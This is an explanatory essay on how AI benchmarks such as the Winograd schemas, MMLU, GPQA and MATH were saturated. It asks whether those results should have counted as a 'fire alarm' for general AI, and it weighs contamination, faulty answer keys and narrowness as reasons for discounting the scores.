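# Benchmark saturation as a failed warning signal for general AI

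## What would count as an alarm for general AI?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Since 2019 they have built a series of benchmarks that they meant to stay hard: the knowledge exams MMLU and GPQA, sets of competition mathematics, the ARC-AGI puzzles, and Humanity's Last Exam. Models reached or neared the top of each within months or a few years. General AI, or AGI, means AI that can do or learn roughly the full range of intellectual tasks people can, though definitions differ, and much of the disagreement about how near it is comes from disagreement about the definition. Should models' repeated success on the hardest tests people can write have warned everyone that general AI was close? Many observers thought not. They attributed the scores to leaked questions, narrow skill or a badly chosen test, and sometimes they had a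 point.

People usually call such a warning a "fire alarm", a term that comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI. In a 2017 essay, he argued that general AI has no fire alarm and never will. He used the term in a specific sense, which he took from an experiment in social psychology.

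### The smoke-filled room

In 1968 Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room through a vent. Of the students who sat alone, 75 percent reported it. When three unsuspecting students sat together, someone reported it in only three of eight groups, even though the smoke grew thick enough to make them cough. When a student sat with two actors told to ignore the smoke, only 10 percent reported it.

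The groups of three reported less often than they would have if each student had acted independently. At the rate of the students who were alone, the chance of all three sitting still would have been 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or under 2 percent, so nearly every group should have produced a report. The samples were small, though. Weird Universe's *The Smoke-Filled Room* quotes the experimenters' book, which shows that the famous 10 percent is one student out of ten.

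Yudkowsky attributed the result to pluralistic ignorance. Nobody wants to look panicky over something that may be harmless, so each person acts calm while checking the others, who are acting calm for the same reason. He argued that a fire alarm works mainly by making it common knowledge that leaving is acceptable, meaning that everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it. This removes the risk of looking foolish. The alarm's main value can't be as evidence, since most alarms are false and smoke under a door is a better sign of fire. A siren can therefore empty a building when smoke, though stronger evidence, does not.

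The general finding that people are less likely to help when others are present has held up well. *Bystander Effect*, by Barleben and O'Mahony, describes a 1981 review in which people on their own helped more often than people in groups in 48 of 56 comparisons. It concludes that the effect is robust but varies with who the bystanders are and how they relate to the victim. But the podcast Skeptoid reports a study of video footage in which someone stepped in during about 90 percent of public conflicts, and having more bystanders made help more likely. The difference may be that a street fight is much less ambiguous than haze from a vent.

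*Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments* (Kinateder and Warren, 2016) found that a fire alarm does not reliably stop people from taking cues from each other, which is a more awkward result for Yudkowsky. The study used an alarm with a siren and strobe instead of smoke, and tested 150 people, half in a real room and half in a virtual copy of it. Of the 50 people who were alone, 26 left. When a bystander ignored the alarm, 9 of 50 left, and when a bystander walked out, 38 of 50 did. In the real room, 91 percent recognized the sound as a fire alarm and only 20 percent thought it was part of the experiment, so most of those who stayed had not simply guessed that the alarm was staged.

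Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, used the same observation in a reply to Yudkowsky. She agreed that fear of embarrassment slows people down, but argued that literal fire alarms often fail to produce the common knowledge he credited them with, and that societies mostly don't escape dangers that way. She collected a month's worth of examples of people ignoring alarms in airports, hospitals and their own homes. In her account, concern grows as evidence accumulates and discussion escalates, and a few people raise the problem early despite looking silly. The 38 who followed somebody out of the door give her view some support. For Yudkowsky, a benchmark result that falls short of an alarm leaves nearly everyone inactive, while for Grace it can add to the evidence, and each person decides how much evidence is enough.

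### Why Yudkowsky expected every sign to stay arguable

Yudkowsky predicted that people would always be able to dispute any signs that general AI was near, and that only a running general AI would settle the matter. He based his case partly on history. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction; three years later he oversaw the first one. If the people closest to the work could not foresee these advances, the average researcher has little chance of foreseeing general AI. The timing depends on what the best-informed group knows, but everyone else judges by what they know themselves and by how hard the work feels with current tools.

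He supported this with a survey of researchers who had presented at two leading machine learning conferences. Some were asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, and their combined answer gave a 50% chance within 121 years. Others were asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their answer was 44 years. Such a large gap between two nearly identical questions suggests that few respondents had much of a model behind their forecasts.

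Yudkowsky wrote that prominent researchers had, in a way, already published their conditions for alarm. They would believe general AI was imminent when they could see how to build it with current tools, when their own jobs stopped feeling difficult, or when a machine impressed them in ways that still seemed magical, such as by being smart in conversation. The first two conditions would be met too late to be useful, and he treated the third as general AI having already arrived.

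Yudkowsky also sketched the last years before general AI, when he expected sceptics still to be complaining of "no AIs writing computer science papers, or holding a truly sensible conversation". As of late 2026, AI models hold sensible conversations on almost any subject, and they find and write up new results in computer science. He had called the scenario around this line implausibly specific, so one shouldn't judge it too strictly, but either his guess about what AI would still be unable to do was wrong or general AI is further off than it looks. His broader claim has held up better, since people kept arguing about how close general AI is after AI models could do both.

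Part of this pattern has an older name, the "AI effect", which is the habit of no longer calling a thing intelligent once a machine does it. Chess is the standard example. Some people had expected that building a machine able to beat the world champion would take real progress toward general intelligence. After IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, most people concluded that a machine could apparently play chess superbly with methods that were good for little else. Enthusiasts complain that this is moving the goalposts. Yudkowsky thought there was more to it, because the first impressive feats machines achieve will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated.

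Go was harder to dismiss than chess. People had expected that computers would master Go, too, only when general AI was near, and in 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Yudkowsky looked at how AlphaGo worked and thought that, unlike Deep Blue, it came from applying fairly general learning techniques to one game. He changed his own estimates as a result, but he could not show that others should change theirs, because anyone could still reply that Go, like chess, had turned out to be easier than it looked.

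### The Winograd prediction

The essay also describes a conference panel where most of the famous researchers on stage agreed that general AI was very far off. Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive feat they felt sure no machine would manage within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. One was a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them, and the other was a score of 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, by any technique.

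Yudkowsky took the silence as a sign that the panelists' talk of decades rested on no model of progress. That seems harsh, because naming the *least* impressive impossible thing requires searching through a great many things. The panelists had to do it on the spot, in front of an audience that included Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, whose staff might go and do whatever they named. Even someone with an excellent model would have gone quiet, but we can check the answers the panelists gave.

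A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, and that difference changes what a pronoun refers to. In the standard example, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large or too small. "It" is the trophy if the word is "large" and the suitcase if the word is "small." People work this out without noticing. Rules of thumb such as "pick the nearest noun" get one sentence of the pair right and the other wrong, so they do no better than chance. Hector Levesque proposed the test in 2010 as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. His test would be easy to mark and hard to game, and it seemed to require common sense. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that people score around 95 percent, while the best of six systems at the only contest ever run,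 in 2016, got 58 percent on a set of similar pronoun problems.

Yudkowsky did not name the conference, but his description fits a January 2017 meeting in Asilomar, California. The programme in Conn (2017), *Beneficial AI 2017*, lists a panel on human-level AI that included Hassabis, and it lists Yudkowsky among the guests. If that was the conference, the two years ended in January 2019, and the panelist was right by a few months. The timeline in Kocijan and colleagues gives scores of 72.5 percent in May 2019, 89.0 percent on a related set in June, and 90.1 percent on the standard collection in November.

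In 2017 Yudkowsky thought the panelist might be getting nervous, because a paper had just reported about 70 percent on Winograd schemas. That advance barely showed on the original collection, where *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance result to 2018, at 57.1 percent. Anyone watching that score for a warning would have seen almost no progress for eight years and then the whole rise in under two. The panelist's forecast was correct, but nobody could have told from it what would happen in the third year.

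The dishwasher task has remained a challenge for longer. In January 2026 the company Figure AI released a video of its humanoid robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher, performing 61 actions in four minutes with no human help. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* pointed out that the company gave no error rates and that the dishes were plastic, so the video didn't test whether the robot could avoid breaking them. A month later Merritt (2026), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, described a home robot offered for the same chore that still needed help with it. In 2017 the two feats had seemed similarly difficult, at least to the people on that stage.

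### What a benchmark measures, and the three objections

The Winograd collection illustrates most of the parts of a benchmark. Its standard version has 273 sentences with two possible answers each. Guessing earns 50 percent, so the useful part of the scale starts there. The human baseline, the score a stated group of people reached under stated conditions, is about 95 percent. The ceiling, the highest score reachable in practice, is below 100 percent when some of the official answers are wrong.

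A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the ceiling that it no longer distinguishes them. On a small test of 273 questions, a model that scores 90 percent has a margin of error of about three and a half points either way, so another model at 92 may be better or may have been lucky. The same test still easily distinguishes a person's answers from coin flips. Models that saturate a benchmark did get the answers right, but their scores no longer show which of them is ahead, or how far past the top of the scale any of them could go.

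Observers who doubt that a high score means much usually raise one of three objections, and the Winograd test drew them all.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. The Winograd sentences had been on a public web page for years, and hundreds of articles had reprinted the one about the trophy, so a model trained on web text may already have seen them. The remedy is a held-out test, whose questions stay private. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the collection, has another 60 schemas that he has never published.

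The narrowness objection is that the skill, though real, does not carry over to other tasks. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter raised it in an email to Davis in February 2011, eight years before the test was beaten. He expected "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" to solve the puzzle without advancing language understanding. Ed Hovy, another researcher, remarked the same year that a smart graduate student could probably solve it, and it was a graduate student, Vid Kocijan, whose system scored the 72.5 percent.

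Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. The Winograd schemas, which were meant to test commonsense reasoning, fell short partly because some of their sentences could be solved by word association. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. The word "repaired" is associated more with roofs than with trees, so a system can choose the right answer without common sense. Critics found 37 such sentences among the 273. Kocijan and colleagues went further and concluded that solving Winograd schemas is no surrogate for commonsense reasoning, "let alone for intelligence".

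The objections were sound as criticism of the test, but they gave no reason to ignore the method that beat it in 2019. The successful systems were language models trained on very large bodies of text and then tuned on problems of this kind. Earlier entrants had mostly relied on hand-built knowledge of the published examples, which didn't help them on new ones. Yudkowsky judged Deep Blue and AlphaGo by how general their methods were, and by that standard the 2019 result was like AlphaGo's. Training on text at scale later produced the models that people now talk to.

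People still look to benchmarks for an alarm, for understandable reasons. Anyone can read a published score and know that everyone else can read it too, which is part of what common knowledge requires. Nobody disputes which of two scores is higher. Benchmark makers also fix the questions in advance, which ought to prevent the AI effect, where people raise the standard for intelligence once a machine has met it.

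When a siren works, it is because people agreed beforehand what to do on hearing it. Benchmark makers seldom say in advance what people should believe once a machine passes. In 2012, after Leora Morgenstern presented the Winograd challenge at a conference, the computer scientist Craig Boutilier asked its proposers whether a system's passing would alone convince them it was intelligent. Ten years later, after the test had been passed, Morgenstern and Davis answered that it would not.

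## What happened when models passed the knowledge exams, MMLU and GPQA?

In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, which introduced the MMLU exam, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) wrote in advance that to succeed, a model would have to be well-rounded, know a great deal about the world and develop expert-level problem solving. They thought this would make the exam "an enduring and informative goalpost". They made no claim about general AI, but others soon used MMLU as something close to a test of it. In *MMLU-Pro*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) describe MMLU as the standard test for tracking progress toward "expert-level intelligence", meaning performance that matches the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of tasks.

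Hendrycks and colleagues wanted a test that would last. Models had outscored people on GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, within a year, and on SuperGLUE, its harder successor, in about the same time. Yet the same models plainly understood language less well than people do, so the tests had to be missing something. The team decided to test subjects that people have to study instead of linguistic skill.

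Graduate and undergraduate students collected MMLU's 15,908 questions from free online sources, such as practice papers for the US medical licensing exam. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, with at least 100 test questions in each. One medical question describes a patient after throat surgery, gives three blood values and asks which damaged blood vessel caused them. Every question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25 percent.

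Crowd workers with no special training scored 34.5 percent on MMLU. The MMLU team estimated that experts would score 89.8 percent, without testing any. For sections taken from real exams with published results, they used the score of a candidate at the 95th percentile, which is about 87 percent for medical licensing. For the other sections, they made what they called an educated guess. The expert figure therefore combines the scores of very strong candidates in 57 subjects, and probably no single person could match it.

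The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored 43.9 percent on MMLU, while three smaller versions stayed close to chance. UnifiedQA, a smaller model tuned on other question sets, scored higher, at 48.9 percent. GPT-3's scores also varied widely by subject. It got 69 percent on US foreign policy and 26 percent on college chemistry, and it did better at college medicine than at elementary arithmetic.

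Hendrycks and colleagues doubted that larger models alone would fix this. A model ten times the size needs about five times as much text, and people have written little about esoteric subjects. The researchers also tried to make a smaller model specialize in law by training it on 1.6 million case summaries, and it scored 36.1 percent on the law questions.

### The rise and the plateau

GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent on MMLU in March 2023, two and a half years after the test appeared, and scores barely rose after that. Wang and colleagues found that leading models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta in the first half of 2024 all scored between 86 and 87 percent. GPT-4o reached 87.4 percent, a gain of one point, although it had improved by more than ten points on a set of competition mathematics problems. *MMLU-CF* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) lists a later version of GPT-4o at 88.0 percent.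 By early 2026, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counted MMLU among the tests on which the best systems equal or exceed people.

A gap of one or two points between the top companies' models on MMLU meant little. The test has about 14,000 questions, so the sampling error is only half a point, but Wang and colleagues found that rewording the instructions could change a model's score by four or five points.

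MMLU scores rose 44 points from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. Critics gave several reasons why this gain might overstate what the models had learned, and most of them can be checked against data.

### What 88 percent means when the answer key has mistakes

Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Are We Done with MMLU?* that 6.49 percent of the exam is faulty, after 14 experts checked 100 questions from each subject and traced them to their original source where possible. Virology was by far the worst subject, with faults in 57 percent of the sample, including a suggestion to prevent Ebola outbreaks by sending the American army to West Africa. Under one official answer in formal logic, a formula is correct but the same formula without its redundant brackets is wrong. Some chemistry questions were copied incorrectly, so that the end of the question became option A and option D was lost.

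Suppose an exam has 1,000 questions and the official answers to 60 of them are wrong. Someone who knows everything will score 94 percent. If a model never happens to give one of the wrong official answers, a score of 88 percent means it missed 60 of the other 940 questions. Raising its score to 93 percent would cut those mistakes to 10, a sixfold drop.

The other extreme is a model that gives all 60 of the key's wrong answers, because it has memorised them or because it makes the same mistakes as the key's author. A model like that scoring 88 percent has answered 820 of the 940 sound questions correctly, or 87.2 percent, and one scoring 93 percent has answered 92.6 percent of them correctly. So a score of 88 percent could correspond to anything from 87.2 to 93.6 percent on the sound questions. Any score above 94 percent must include some answers that match errors in the key.

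Gema and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60 percent on MMLU's virology questions by the official answers, and 91 percent on the sound questions alone. Only about 43 percent of the questions were sound, so it must have matched the official answer on a fair number of the faulty ones. That isn't always suspicious, because some faulty questions are merely unclear and a model can still work out which option the writer intended. For the same reason, MMLU's true ceiling is probably a little above 93.5 percent. But in law and formal logic, models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, which Gema and colleagues thought might be a sign of memorisation.

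Faulty answers in the answer key can account for at most five points of the 44-point rise. GPT-4o would have gained about six and a half points if it had reproduced every faulty answer, but GPT-3 would already have matched a quarter of them by luck. More likely, the errors hid part of the rise.

MMLU's faulty questions also make it unclear when models caught up with experts. Hendrycks and colleagues based their estimate of expert accuracy, 89.8 percent, largely on real exams, whose answer keys are presumably right. An expert at that level would lose marks on MMLU's faulty questions and might score only 84 percent. GPT-4's score of 86.4 percent in March 2023 seemed just short of expert level, but by this estimate the model may already have reached it.

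### Lucky guesses and the order of the options

A person who knows the answer to a multiple-choice question will pick it whether it comes first or last. In *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024) tested whether ten openly available models do the same. They gave credit only when a model chose correctly both in the original order and after a shuffle. Under this rule, the best model, a version of Meta's Llama 3, fell from 80.3 to 75.3 percent, and the weakest, Google's Gemma 7B, fell from 51.7 to 38.0 percent. Gupta and colleagues saw these drops as a serious lack of robustness.

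Guessing alone would produce much of the drop, though. A model that knows 73.7 percent of the answers and guesses the rest gets one guess in four right, so it scores 80.3. Under the stricter rule it has to guess right twice, which happens one time in sixteen, so its score falls to 75.4. Llama 3 scored 75.3 under that rule. Some weaker models fell further than guessing predicts. Falcon 40B should have scored about 43 percent but scored 39.8, so the order of the options did affect it.

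Lucky guesses can't explain the rise in MMLU scores, because guessing raises low scores more than high ones. GPT-3's 43.9 percent is about what a test-taker would score by knowing a quarter of the answers and guessing the rest. To match GPT-4o's 88 percent, the test-taker would need to know 84 percent of the answers. Correcting for guessing therefore widens the gap between the two models from 44 points to 59.

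### Leaked questions

Contamination is the more serious objection, since MMLU's questions came from the public web, where models get most of their training text. Hendrycks and colleagues checked for this at the start, reasoning that if GPT-3 had memorised questions, their wording would be unusually predictable to it in the subjects where it scored well. They found no such pattern, but that result applied only to the models of 2020. Four years later, Zhao and colleagues gave some models an MMLU question without its four options, and the models reproduced all four exactly.

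Zhao and colleagues built MMLU-CF as a replacement for MMLU. They collected 2.7 million multiple-choice questions from public websites, had GPT-4o rate their difficulty, and picked 20,000 that were generally harder than MMLU's. They reworded the questions, shuffled the options and, in about half of them, replaced one option with "None of the other choices". They published half the set and kept the other half secret. If a model later does much better on the public half, people will know that those questions have leaked.

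GPT-4o scored 73.4 percent on the secret half, 14.6 points below its MMLU score. A step-by-step breakdown in the same paper suggests that contamination doesn't explain the whole gap. GPT-4o scored 79.8 on the new questions in their original form. Rewording and shuffling, which should hurt a model that relies on memory without making the questions harder, lowered its score by 1.9 points. The "None of the other choices" option, which makes a question harder for anyone, lowered it by another 4.5. The remaining 8.2 points are the difference between MMLU and the new questions before any rewriting. Memory of MMLU may explain some of that difference, and the deliberate selection of harder questions presumably explains some too.

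So leaks could account for up to about ten of the 44 points, leaving 34. A weakness of this estimate is that the secret questions also came from public websites, so a model may have seen the originals and could sometimes recall them despite the rewording. Zhao and colleagues found that the same rewriting lowered GPT-4o's score more on MMLU itself than on the new questions, so some leakage seems likely.

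Comparing two models gives a better idea of how much memorisation mattered. From GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, scores rose by 16.6 points on MMLU and 15.2 on the secret questions. If GPT-4o had got ahead mainly by memorising MMLU, most of its lead should have vanished on questions it could not have memorised in that form. Subtracting the maximum effects of both faulty answers and leaks still leaves 29 of the 44 points.

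### The harder version

Wang and colleagues blamed the plateau on the faulty questions, on having only three wrong options to rule out, and on questions that called for recall more than reasoning. They did not think contamination was the main problem. As evidence that the questions relied more on recall, they noted that most models did no better on MMLU when they worked through a problem step by step. This is an objection about construct validity. It leaves the scores unchanged, but it means that a high score fell short of showing the "expert-level problem solving" that Hendrycks and colleagues had hoped for.

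Researchers released MMLU-Pro in June 2024 to remedy MMLU's saturation. They removed 5,886 MMLU questions that at least five of eight small models had answered correctly. This is a mild form of adversarial filtering, which means building a test from questions that current models get wrong. They also added college-level problems from three other collections and had GPT-4 Turbo write more wrong answers, so that most questions now have ten options. Experts then removed bad questions and supposedly wrong options that were actually correct.

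On the resulting 12,032 questions, GPT-4o's score dropped to 72.6 percent. Its lead over GPT-4 Turbo grew from one point to nine, and working step by step now raised its score by 19 points. Its scores were still uneven, at 79 percent in psychology and 51 percent in law, so it was not the well-rounded model that MMLU's makers had in mind.

By early 2026 this test was also saturated. Stanford HAI lists Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 91.2 percent, with the top 15 models all at about 87 or higher. OpenAI's o1 is third at 89.3, within two points of the record, though it came out in December 2024, only half a year after the test. Critics had thought MMLU was easy because it had four options and rewarded recall. The newer test addressed both criticisms by offering ten options and requiring more reasoning, and scores started lower but still rose.

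### How experts wrote and checked GPQA

MMLU's makers found their questions online, which was cheap but caused many of the benchmark's problems. David Rein, Betty Li Hou and colleagues paid people to write new questions for GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"), which they finished in late 2023. Unlike MMLU's makers, they wanted to study how people can supervise an AI model that knows more than they do, a problem researchers call scalable oversight. They did not set out to detect general AI.

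An experiment of this sort needs questions that have a known answer but that the person doing the supervising can't simply look up. One of GPQA's makers explained in a post on an NYU website how the team got them:

1. An expert in biology, physics or chemistry wrote a question with four options, which took roughly half an hour.
2. Another expert in the same field tried to answer it and gave feedback, and the writer could then revise the question.
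3. A further expert tried the revised version.
4. Three skilled people from other fields tried it as well, with the whole web at their disposal and a large bonus for getting it right. They spent more than 35 minutes on an average question.

Experts earned almost $100 an hour, and the project cost about $120,000.

According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people from other fields scored 34 percent on GPQA's final set of 448 questions, nine points better than chance. So the questions were hard to google. Experts in the right field scored 65 percent, and GPT-4 scored 39.

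The experts' 65 percent looks low for their own subject, partly because an expert who disagreed with a question's writer was marked wrong even if the writer had made the mistake. The team reviewed the disagreements and found that the expert admitted a mistake in a quarter of them. Counting those as agreement raises the figure to 74 percent. The other 26 percent may be bad questions, or good questions that the expert got wrong without realizing it.

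Most people now use a subset of 198 questions called GPQA Diamond. Most non-experts got these questions wrong, while either both experts answered correctly or one did and the other made a clear mistake. Selecting questions this way makes the set cleaner but also raises the human baseline, because it favours questions that experts got right. Rein and colleagues report that experts scored about 81 percent on Diamond, and the 65 percent figure is for the larger set. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists the 65 percent figure next to Diamond scores. "Above expert level" is therefore imprecise, at least for Diamond scores in the seventies, which are above 65 percent but below the experts' 81 percent.

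### From 39 percent to 96

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, passed the experts' lower figures of 65 and 74 percent. Nori et al. (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, date this to within roughly a year of GPQA's release. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at the research organisation Epoch AI, recalls a big jump around o1 in its podcast episode *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, but he puts full saturation only in the winter of 2025, two years after the test was made. He considers the test to have lasted well and credits the expensive checking.

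In 2025 Google reported a GPQA Diamond score of 86.4 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch AI got 84.8 percent in its own test, so Google had not inflated the score by much. Vals AI, which tests models independently, has stopped running GPQA on new models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a February 2026 model, was still first on its *GPQA Diamond* page in September, with 95.45 percent. The highest score on Artificial Analysis's page is 96.3 percent, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

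A score of 96.3 percent on the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond means about seven wrong answers. The margin of error is close to three points either way, so the test can no longer rank the leading models. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* called GPQA "clearly saturated", while *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, published the same month, still described GPQA Diamond as a meaningful way to tell the best systems apart.

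Scores have risen 57 points since GPT-4, and bad questions could explain some of that gain. On the most pessimistic assumption, Diamond is as faulty as the full collection, and a model that knew all the science would score about 74 percent. The last 22 points would then come from guessing what mistakes the writers had made, leaving 35 that bad questions can't explain. The NYU post describes a quantum computing question with errors in its wording and formula, which an expert could still answer as intended by ruling out the other options. But the post's author thinks few such questions got into Diamond, and Nori et al. cite an independent audit that found the large majority of Diamond's questions valid, so bad questions probably account for a few points of the rise.

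Flaws in the tests may even explain most of the questions that models still miss. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed questions from other tests that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had apparently failed on every attempt. In three collections of exercises and exam-style problems, they blamed the question, the official answer or the grading software for 148 of 152 failures, and the model for the other four. In one case, the software gave no credit for an answer that equals the official one after a line of algebra. The physicists reviewed only failures in these collections, so they could not catch wrong answers that had received credit, and their corrections could only raise scores.

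Contamination is harder to estimate for GPQA than for MMLU. Epoch AI's rerun can't measure it, because it used the same public questions. SuperGPQA, a 2025 collection that covers 285 graduate subjects, provides a rough upper limit. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) gives Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on it as 63.6 percent, about 21 points below what Epoch AI measured on GPQA Diamond. The two tests differ in subjects and difficulty, so memorization surely explains only part of that gap. Even if it explained the whole gap, about 25 points of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 46-point gain over GPT-4 would remain.

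Epoch AI found that, beyond a certain size, models gain about 12 points on Diamond for every tenfold increase in training computation. At that rate, going from 39 percent to 96 would have required a more than ten-thousandfold increase, so new methods must account for much of the gain. Burnham recalls that the reasoning models that jumped ahead on GPQA also saturated several mathematics tests at once, which would not have happened if companies had only tuned their models for science questions like GPQA's.

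### What people said when models passed the experts

Many people began calling Diamond a test of "PhD-level science", and Stanford HAI uses that label in its charts. The label suggests that a model that can do GPQA Diamond can do PhD-level science, but the host of the Epoch AI podcast told his guests that this reasoning fails at some point. Burnham thought this criticism was slightly overstated. He was fairly sure that models that do well on Diamond can also answer other questions of the same type. That is a modest claim, because answering four-option questions written by someone else is a small part of a scientist's job.

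Nori et al. make a similar point with GDPval, an OpenAI test in which professionals from 44 occupations judge finished work without knowing who made it. In 2025, after models had passed the experts on GPQA, the judges rated the best model's work as good as a human expert's, or better, in just under half of the tasks. That is far below the 85 percent that a leading model scored on Diamond that year, and it supports the narrowness objection. Nori et al. put more weight on the trend, because the figure had roughly tripled in one generation of models. They also observe that when models overtake experts, they have repeatedly gone from well below them to above them in only one or two years.

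Test builders usually responded to saturation by making another test. Wang and colleagues wrote that they wanted to track progress toward expert-level intelligence, and when scores clustered just below the experts' estimated level, they took it as a reason to re-examine MMLU. The Epoch AI episode is billed as explaining why saturation "isn't as alarming as it seems", and the concern there is whether anyone can still build benchmarks fast enough and who will pay for them. Burnham answered that a saturated benchmark is not a problem and is even informative. A few test builders can't speak for everyone, but they saw the scores first and understood them best.

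Models overtaking the experts on GPQA mattered more directly for scalable oversight. Rein and colleagues had built the test to practice for a time when models knew more than the people checking them, and on questions of this kind that time came about a year later. In their setup, a person who doesn't know the answer supervises a model that might, and a human expert can confirm who was right. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, from July 2026, AI models fill the role of the experts, and a less capable judge has to settle their disagreements.

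## What happened when models mastered competition mathematics?

Contest mathematics avoids several of the faults of MMLU and GPQA. A contest problem has one definite answer that many people have checked, nobody has to invent wrong options, and organisers write new problems every year. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) appeared half a year after MMLU and introduced MATH, a collection of 12,500 problems from American high school contests, including the AMC exams and the much harder AIME.

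The MATH benchmark was designed to measure problem-solving rather than routine calculation. Problem-solving here meant analysing a problem, picking good heuristics from a large set and chaining them together. In one problem, Tom has a red marble, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones, and the model must work out how many different pairs he can choose. The answer is seven: a pair of yellows, or any of six pairs in two colours. The problems cover seven subjects and five levels of difficulty, with AIME problems at level 5. A model writes its final answer in a marked box and a program compares it with the official one, so guessing rarely works.

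For a human baseline, six university students each spent an hour on 20 of the problems, doing the arithmetic by hand. One student who disliked mathematics got 8 right. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) got 18 right and made arithmetic slips on the other two.

The best model scored 6.9 percent. It was a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the team had first trained it on millions of easier exercises. GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger but without that extra training, scored 5.2 percent. Making GPT-2 fifteen times larger had raised its score from 5.4 to 6.9 percent, or about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, gaining another 33 points would take 26 more tenfold increases. Hendrycks and colleagues calculated that if the trend held, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters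 to reach 40 percent.

"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" concluded that larger models alone would not solve MATH and that the field needed new algorithms. The paper made no claim about general AI. It said that even a score of 40 percent would be impressive, though such a score would have consequences for cheating on homework.

### How the scores rose

In June 2022, Google's Minerva scored 50 percent with 540 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3. The forecast had assumed that methods would stay the same, but Google had trained Minerva on a great deal of extra scientific and mathematical text and prompted it to write out its working before answering.

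When Hendrycks and colleagues had their models write out their working in 2021, the models did worse. A language model produces text piece by piece, with each piece based on the text so far, so written steps can serve as scratch paper, but they help only if most of them are right. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and one mistake ruins the answer. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time will solve the problem in 11 percent of attempts. At 99 percent per step, it will succeed in 90 percent of them. This may partly explain why scores on MATH went from very poor to excellent so fast.

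The next change was reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A model attempts each problem many times, a program checks only the final answers, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct ones more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues had put answers in a box so that a program could grade them, and this format also suited training. OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was the first prominent model trained this way. OpenAI reported that it solved 74 percent of that year's AIME problems on a single attempt, compared with 12 percent for GPT-4o.

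Researchers had also been using an easier test, GSM8K, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has about 8,500 school word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Top models had scored above 95 percent on it by June 2024, according to *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024). In the spring of 2025, about four years after MATH was released, *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) described GSM8K and MATH as effectively "solved" and the 2024 and 2025 AIME as close to saturation.

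### A fresh copy of GSM8K

Anyone could download GSM8K with its answers, so people suspected contamination. Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI tested this by building a similar benchmark called GSM1k. Annotators looked at three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones of similar difficulty without using language models. Other people then solved each new problem without seeing the intended solution, and the team discarded problems where the answers disagreed. It kept 1,205 of 2,108 problems and did not publish them.

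The comparison is valid only if the new test is as hard as the one it copies. The team showed people four old problems and one new one, and paid them for spotting the new one. They were right 21.8 percent of the time, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing. People working under a time limit also solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones.

The models whose scores fell most did 8 percent worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K, the benchmark it imitates. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did better on GSM8K. Models that were better at predicting GSM8K's wording also tended to drop further, which suggests that they had memorised part of it. But the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hardly dropped, and some versions of Claude did better on GSM1k. Even Phi-2, which lost 6 percent, solved more than half of the GSM1k problems, which it could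 not have seen before.

Zhang and colleagues thought it more likely that strong models learn to solve the problems even if they have seen the questions than that the leading companies had kept test questions out of their training data more carefully. They pointed out that Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family whose score did not drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Under either explanation, leaked questions account for very little of the scores above 95 percent.

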